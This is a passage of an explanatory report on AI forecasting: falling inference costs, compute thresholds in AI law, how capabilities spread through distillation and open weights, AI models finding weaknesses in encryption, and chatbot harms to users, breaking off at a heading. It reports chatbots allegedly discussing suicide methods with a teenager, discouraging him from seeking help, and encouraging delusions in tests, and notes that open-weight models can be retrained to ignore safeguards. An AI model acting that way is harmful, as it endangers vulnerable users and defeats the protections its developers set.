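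General-purpose AI is different because its users keep giving it harder jobs, and because it runs into capacity limits that text messages hardly do. A chip with room in its batch can take another user at almost no cost, like a fibre cable that isn't full. But a long agent task can occupy a large part of a chip for hours, and when the chips are full, someone has to buy more at tens of thousands of dollars each. In this respect, running frontier models is closer to generating solar power, where more output requires more panels. The marginal cost is low compared with a professional's wage but not close to zero.

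The answer to "how fast is AI getting cheaper?" therefore depends on what the forecaster is counting.

| Quantity | Recent change per year |
|---|---|
| List price per token, following each model | Down about 7% |
| List price per token, at equal capability | Down about 40% |
| Cost of a task at fixed quality | Down 5- to 13-fold |
| Cost of the best available performance | Up 3- to 18-fold |
| Anthropic's total computing bill | Up about 4-fold |

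List prices per token are easy to collect but are a poor basis for a forecast. They leave out how many tokens a task takes, and one model's price is almost no help in predicting the price of the model that will replace it.

The total bill has grown more steadily, but this trend can't continue for long. If $40 billion a year quadrupled every year for five years, it would reach $41 trillion, or about a third of the world's present economic output. Limits on money, electricity and chip production will slow the growth well before then, but the growth rate can't be used to predict when.

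The trend in the cost of the best performance is the hardest to extrapolate. A task that costs $10 today would cost $270 in three years at the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range and $58,000 at the high end. The cost can rise only as high as people are willing to pay for a record, or for a job that no cheaper model can do.

Of these costs, the cost of a task at fixed quality is the one a forecaster can reasonably extrapolate for a few years. The exact rate of decline is uncertain but often doesn't matter. Whether costs fall 5-fold or 13-fold a year, a task that costs 10 cents now would cost less than a tenth of a cent in three years, which is negligible compared with a wage. The forecaster should assume a fast fall at first and a slower one later, as Roodman and Bye found, and allow for the possibility that the easier savings run out.

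This changes the calculation that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made. With chips improving 27% a year, it would take about 48 years for anything to become 100,000 times cheaper. It would take less than six years if the cost fell 350-fold in the first two years and then 4.7-fold a year. Nobody has observed a fall that large for a single level of ability, and the period would begin only once some model could do the work at all. The forecaster has to estimate that date separately, because it can't be derived from the cost trend.

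## How fast AI capabilities spread

Once one company's model can do a job, other companies' models can usually do it within a year or so. That is good for customers, but governments worry about who else will be able to do things like break into computer networks or design a weapon. Much AI policy rests on the forecast that dangerous abilities will need huge training runs, so whoever controls the chips and the large runs will control who has those abilities.

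In this forecast, a large training run is the established way to get a capable model. But developers can also train a model to copy a stronger model's answers, download a finished model, use more computation when running a weaker one, or rent chips in a country that can still import them. If these substitutes work well enough, the largest training runs could grow exactly as expected and still be a poor guide to who has which capabilities.

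### Compute thresholds in law

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

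The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, also sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning along with the original training.

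Few organisations can afford training runs of 10^25 operations or more. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 8.5 million chip-hours and cost about $25 million at $3 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $250 million.

Legislators chose training compute because developers can estimate it before training and count it afterwards, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a threshold as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises regulators not to base high-stakes decisions on it directly. Specialists who supported the thresholds therefore knew that compute doesn't measure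 danger, but even an initial filter fails if dangerous models can be trained with less compute than the threshold.

### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how abilities spread as training gets cheaper. A developer invests i dollars, which buy f_h(i) operations on current chips. Current training methods turn those operations into performance p:

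p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the largest investors move further ahead (the performance effect). In the paper's example, a large company is the first to train a model with "Capability X". Medium-sized companies can afford to do the same later, and individuals later still, but by then the large company has a better model.

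Costs can fall very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for that test halved every nine months. Together, these two trends cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year. If language models followed the same path, a training run that cost $100 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would cost about $2.2 million three years later.

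This gives a rough estimate of how long followers need. If costs fall g-fold a year and a follower has 1/k of the leader's budget, then

lag in years = ln k / ln g

With g at 3.6, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.8 years behind, and one with a thousandth is 5.4 years behind.

Leading AI developers have raised their budgets faster than others and stopped publishing many of their methods, which widens the gap in capabilities. The gap narrows on tasks where further improvement is no longer useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a useful advantage there.

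Pilz and colleagues expected most dangerous abilities to appear first at the largest developers and then spread. Governments and developers could use the time in between to prepare defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That may not work in biology, where even a very good protein model might not quickly find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Specialised models may also need very little computation. Pilz and colleagues estimated that training an early AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, 100,000 times below the EU threshold.

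So the model supports the idea that big spenders will lead, but not that they can keep any particular ability to themselves. Its simplest form also assumes that everyone trains their own models, and recent data suggest that followers catch up much faster than this implies. The table uses compute estimates and scores from Epoch AI (2026), whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because their developers haven't disclosed the figures.

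| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If training methods improved at the rate seen in image recognition, they alone would have taken about 2.6 years to make up that difference in compute. Methods for language models may be improving faster, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute may be too high, but it would take a large error to explain the gap between 2.6 years and six months.

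Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points above GPT-4 with just over a quarter of its training compute, which puts it below the EU threshold that GPT-4 exceeds. Epoch AI's training compute estimates for eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 are also below the threshold, all between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but it has to identify the model by something other than training compute.

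### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the strong model's answer, and p is the probability that the weaker model gives to that token. Developers use the same formula when they train on ordinary text. The difference is that the strong model's answers can show each step of a solution, so the weaker model doesn't have to discover those steps by trial and error.

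When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it tested how much a smaller model gains from training on a stronger model's answers. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%.

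Distillation can take very little computation. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with answers from a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. It roughly doubled the model's score on the same competition. The open-weight model already had most of the ability, and its developer had paid for the expensive training.

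American companies forbid competitors to train on their models' answers, but enforcement is difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the size of DeepSeek-V3's training data. At $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $800,000.

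Enforcement seems to have improved since then. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

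### Open weights and extra computation

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6 million. The model is a file of about 60 gigabytes, and as with AlphaFold's database, one more copy costs almost nothing. It takes eight minutes to download on a fast home connection and fits on a single data-centre chip.

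A developer that sells access to a closed model can block a user or add a safeguard later. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can train the model to ignore its safeguards. For a dangerous ability, the date that matters may therefore be when the first model with that ability can be downloaded, rather than when most developers can afford to train one.

Users can also get more out of a weak model by running it for longer. Suppose it solves a problem on a fraction q of its attempts, and the user can tell when an answer is right. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

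1 − (1 − q)^n

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model from DeepSeek released in November 2025, used a more elaborate version of making many attempts. It wrote many candidate proofs for each problem, checked them for errors and refined the best ones. It scored 118 out of 120 on a 2024 mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, in which the best human score was 90.

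Making repeated attempts works best where the results are easy to check. Running a program meant to break into a computer shows whether it works, but testing a new molecule takes a laboratory. A hundred attempts also cost a hundred times as much as one, although inference costs are falling rapidly, which makes this less of an obstacle each year. Laws based on training compute don't count the computation used for these attempts.

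### Renting chips abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could still use the same chips without bringing them into China, by renting them from a data centre operator in a country such as Malaysia. The company would send its program and data over the internet and download the trained model. It would still need a large training run.

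American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By early November, Nvidia itself was restricting Chinese customers' rentals of its chips through overseas cloud companies. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that these companies faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

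BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

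The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

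With 760 chips at DeepSeek's reported efficiency, a company could train another DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. A training run of 10^25 operations would take 15 months, and one using as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 would take more than eight years. The rule could make it very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but a company could still train a model like those Chinese companies released in 2025.

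The rule may already be causing delays. The sources quoted by The Business Times expect it to push the release of GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later. They also say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

### How far behind open models are

Most estimates of the lag between open and closed models measure the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open models will need to reach that score.

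The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those with private questions. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model for the kinds of problems in a well-known test.

Governments run their own comparisons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute for hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also covers hacking and includes a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

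| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Hacking abilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking abilities, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
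| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Set of benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

A reasonable estimate of the gap is four to ten months, and the higher figures come from tests that are harder to prepare for. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average of three months, so the gap on its index has not been closing.

Models that run on a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI used several benchmarks to estimate that open models small enough for a single gaming graphics card lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Scores in its 2026 index are consistent with a similar lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters, which take up about 18 gigabytes when stored in 4 bits each. It scored 145 in February 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. The best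 closed model that month scored 157. The lag on a home computer is probably somewhat longer, because storing the parameters in 4 bits reduces accuracy.

### Does compute still decide who leads?

The best defence of the original forecast is that no follower has taken the lead by any of these routes. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index in May 2026 was closed and came from a large American company with plenty of chips. More compute doesn't always produce a better model, even among these companies. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about eight times as much as GPT-5, yet it scored lower. But nobody has reached the frontier with a small budget. Chips also determine how many copies of a model its owner can run, which matters for large-scale uses.

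Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that going beyond existing limits might still take more powerful base models and larger-scale training. The delay to GLM-5.5 fits this view, though the only evidence for the cause of the delay comes from one unnamed source.

Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in real ability. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's successor model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

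This objection has weakened, however. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement in January 2025. By August 2026, they considered Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Both sides can be right, because they are partly forecasting different things. Compute predicts fairly well who will have the best model next year, but poorly who will have today's best abilities by then. The second question matters more for a fixed danger, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network. That ability still spreads if the lag is ten months instead of four, though defenders get more time to fix their software.

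The crackdown of late 2026 should help show how much followers depend on copying. If distillation explains most of their speed, a company that loses access to stronger models should fall back towards the lag for training alone, which is around two years for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget. If the lag stays under a year, the followers' own research must explain more of their progress. But the United States tightened access to chips and to model outputs at almost the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers would learn more from a developer that lost access to only one, such as a Chinese company with enough domestic chips but no access to American models.

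Evaluators could test the thresholds directly by tracking one dangerous ability at a time. For each ability, they would choose a private test and record when the first closed model, the first open-weight model and the first model that runs on a home computer passed it, along with each model's training compute. The thresholds would be working if models trained with less than 10^25 operations kept failing for years after the leading models passed. If such models passed within months, lawmakers would need another way to identify dangerous models.

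Moonshot's release schedule will also be informative. Its newest model is three months old on average if it makes a major release every six months, and six months old if it makes one every twelve. If each release still brings the company to the same distance from the frontier, the new rule adds only about three months to its average lag. But if each release brings only as much progress as a six-month release used to, Moonshot falls another six months behind every year.

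## AI risks that came by routes few were measuring

Lawmakers who set a threshold in training compute assume that danger will come from the largest training runs. Plans for other risks also depend on a guess about how the danger will arise, and planners tend to favour a route they can measure. For about a decade, governments scheduled the replacement of the internet's encryption around the arrival of quantum computers, a date that experts estimated every year. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of that encryption while testing AI models.

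### Why encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. This is fairly simple if two people already share a secret key, but a shopper and an online shop have never met to agree on one. In public-key encryption, the shop publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a private key that unscrambles it. The two keys are mathematically related, so in principle anyone could calculate the private key from the public one. The system is secure only if that calculation takes too long to be practical.

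The security of RSA, which three researchers published in 1978, depends on factoring being hard. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some trial and error. The owner of a typical RSA key picks two secret prime numbers of about 300 digits each and publishes their product, which has about 600 digits. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, which would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years.

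Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer and needs much shorter keys. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. The owner picks a secret number k, adds a known point P to itself k times, and publishes the result:

Q = k × P

A computer can calculate Q from k and P in a few hundred steps. The best general method publicly known before December 2026 for recovering k from P and Q takes about √N steps, where N is the number of points. For the common 256-bit curves, that is about 2^128 steps. A billion chips, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about ten trillion years.

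Nobody has published a proof that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust both problems because many people have tried and failed to solve them quickly. Mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

News reports often say that someone has "broken" an algorithm, which can mislead readers. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness, as Schneier (2026) explains in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Suppose a new method cut the work on a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^110. The same billion chips would still need about 41 million years, whereas a cut to 2^80 steps would reduce the time to two weeks.

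### Quantum computers, the threat with a yearly forecast

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so error-prone that a machine may need hundreds of physical qubits for each reliable one. Nobody is known to have built a machine anywhere near large enough.

In 2015 the cryptographer Michele Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break 2,048-bit RSA with a quantum computer by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. From 2019, Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed quantum researchers every year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. The average estimate for the following ten years was between 17 and 31% in 2023, and between 19 and 34% in 2024. (The averages are ranges because respondents chose from bands of probability.)

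Researchers also calculated how large the machine would have to be.

| Estimate for 2,048-bit RSA | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | About 1 billion | About a day |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |

Gidney, a researcher at Google, made the 2025 estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. It assumed the same qubit error rate and speed as the 2019 estimate. The 20-fold reduction came from accepting a longer running time and from better methods, including simpler arithmetic and a denser way to store idle qubits. Over 13 years, the required number of qubits fell about a thousandfold. Better mathematics was already changing the date of the quantum threat, and a forecaster who tracked only the size of the best quantum computers would have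 missed that change.

The official response began in 2015, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told suppliers still using RSA to skip the move to elliptic curves and save their money for algorithms that could resist quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an open competition to find such algorithms and published the first three standards in 2024. The two most widely useful, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. As far as anyone knows, even a quantum computer would take far too long to find the grid point nearest to a given position.

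An American executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to use the new algorithms to exchange keys by 2030 and to sign documents and software by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Agencies must complete the move by 2035. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030.

These dates are earlier than many forecasts for a working quantum computer because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Mosca put the problem as an inequality. An organisation is already too late if

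x + y > z

where x is how many years its data must stay secret, y is how many years it needs to replace its encryption, and z is how many years remain before somebody can break the old kind. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs 8 years to upgrade is too late unless z is at least 28. The inequality holds for any kind of attack, but planners usually filled in z with a date for quantum computers.

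### What the companies and agencies announced

Anthropic published a different result on 30 November 2026, a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. The result confused many people. Bellovin wrote that using the attack would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, though it did lower the company's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use.

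On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the main civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some of the cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

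Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He expected the discovery to remain a national security matter and did not think criminals would be able to use it, which suggests that an attack would be expensive or difficult.

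Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued their own statement on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software patch can't fix them without replacing the algorithm. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice paper. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but will finish in the first half of 2027 instead.

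The companies and agencies have not said which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work, how much computing power they need, or exactly when the companies found them. Whitehouse declined to say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

Specialists looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. In it, the agency tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and accepts RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Schneier later heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Bellovin took the advice on RSA as a sign that AI models had made no progress on factoring.

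This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the guidance refers to the NSA's lists of approved algorithms, and P-256 has been missing from them since 2015 (Wang, 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since then, but offers little evidence. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. An attack on 256-bit curves is probably the best guess, but no official has confirmed it.

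If ordinary computers can exploit the weaknesses, the discovery is a bypass. A forecaster who knew in 2020 exactly when a large quantum computer would arrive would still have been wrong about when people needed to replace their encryption. If an attack takes a quantum computer, the discovery is more like Gidney's, which reduced the size of the machine required. The NSA described the new threat as "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which makes a bypass more likely.

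The two kinds of attack would also spread very differently. A quantum computer would have a huge fixed cost, and few governments or companies could build one. But a mathematical method is text that can be copied for free, although running it may still take a lot of computing. That helps explain the secrecy. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, including a first look at the results. Schneier expects such limits to help for only a few months, until open-weight models catch up. Most comparisons find that these models lag by four to ten months, so this estimate is at the short end.

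### Cryptographers expected mathematical attacks

Cryptographers were watching this route. They have always counted better mathematics as a threat, partly because it has surprised them before. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers factored a 129-digit challenge number in less than a year. Computers had become much faster, but the volunteers also used a method invented after 1977.

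SIKE, a key-exchange method based on maps between elliptic curves, was a candidate in NIST's competition, and its designers expected it to resist quantum computers. In early July 2022, NIST kept it in the competition for further study. By the end of that month, Castryck and Decru had published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, whose attack recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack used a 1997 theorem from a part of geometry few cryptographers knew. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

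Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, found that nearly half of the 69 algorithms in the first round of NIST's competition had turned out weaker than their designers claimed. This gives a rough failure rate for new designs, but not for elliptic curves, which had survived about 40 years of study except for some special curves that mathematicians had found to be weak.

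There were also early signs of AI's part in this. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, another candidate in NIST's process for digital signatures. The other was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most common method for encrypting data with a shared key. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected a system in use.

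Outsiders could check part of that work. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, observes that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the key of a weaker version. A claim that an attack is somewhat faster than the previous best is harder to check, even with a computer-verified proof, because an expert has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Nobody outside the companies and a few governments can make either kind of check on the December findings. The companies could prove they have a strong attack without publishing it by solving one of cryptographers' public challenge problems for elliptic curves.

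The risk had a name and a long history, and by the summer of 2026 there was a public demonstration, but there was no regular forecast. The quantum threat had a yearly survey and a number of qubits to count. No comparable survey asked when somebody might find a mathematical attack on elliptic curves. Such a survey would have been much harder to run, because engineers can list most of what a quantum computer still needs, while a mathematician who knew what was missing from an attack would already have made most of the discovery.

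### How preparing for quantum computers helped

NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the new algorithms as a defence against quantum computers. They also protect against the December findings, because they depend on different mathematics. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive suggested calling them "post-AI" standards.

The forecast of a quantum threat to encryption had the wrong route, or at least not the only one, but it still led to the right preparation. Without it, the world would probably have had no replacement encryption ready. NIST took about eight years to choose and publish its first standards, and companies then needed time to build them into products. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. Many users got it through automatic updates.

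This was partly luck. NIST chose algorithms to resist one particular quantum method, but SIKE resisted that method and was still broken using an ordinary computer. The NSA's advice at first surprised Schneier because the newer algorithms have had much less study and might be more vulnerable to AI. The lattice paper shows that AI companies are looking for attacks on these algorithms. Valsorda finds that reassuring because the best attack they have found so far is apparently completely theoretical.

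Green also wrote in July that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because people were choosing new algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026). An attack on HAWK in 2026 does little harm, but the same attack could have done a great deal in 2036, after millions of devices had started using HAWK.

Engineers can also prepare without guessing which algorithm will fail. They can combine an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, they combined it with an elliptic-curve algorithm, so breaking SIKE in 2022 would not have exposed the messages. Engineers can also build systems that let operators replace an algorithm quickly. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends this because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges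 faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this ability as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

The agencies disagree about how far the discovery should change the schedule. NCSC told organisations to act urgently but kept its existing dates. NIST (2026) urged people to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish earlier dates for retiring the old algorithms. However, a rushed upgrade can take important systems offline.

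### Chatbots and their users

Chatbots have also harmed users in a way that early lists of AI risks covered only briefly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, covers how people could use AI to hurt others through attacks on computers, physical attacks with drones and robots, and political manipulation. It describes chatbots as a tool for fraudsters, who might use long conversations to win a victim's trust, but not as a popular product that could harm customers without anyone intending it.

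Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind came much closer in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They listed 21 risks in six groups, one of them about people's interactions with chatbots. They warned that users who thought of a chatbot as human might trust it too much or tell it private things. They also described a 2020 test in which a medical chatbot advised a pretend patient to commit suicide. Delusions and emotional dependence on a companion chatbot are not among the 21 headings.

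These harms did appear in older and more specialised writing. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and in 1976 he recalled that brief use could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In a 2023 editorial, when there were few documented cases, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis.

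In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and killed himself. The company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help and had discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over suicides and some over delusions in people who, the plaintiffs said, had no history of mental illness.

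Lawsuits contain allegations and don't show how common a problem is. OpenAI published the first large-scale figures in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the problems. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis.

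Experiments give mixed results on whether chatbots leave people worse off. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025 and randomly assigned the type of conversation they had. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, and lonely people may talk to it more. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness for a while, about as much as talking to another person.

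The evidence that chatbots handle crises badly is stronger. Moore and colleagues tested several in 2025 with messages from imaginary people who had delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. The chatbots responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists, and some encouraged the delusions.

### Almost unlimited conversation

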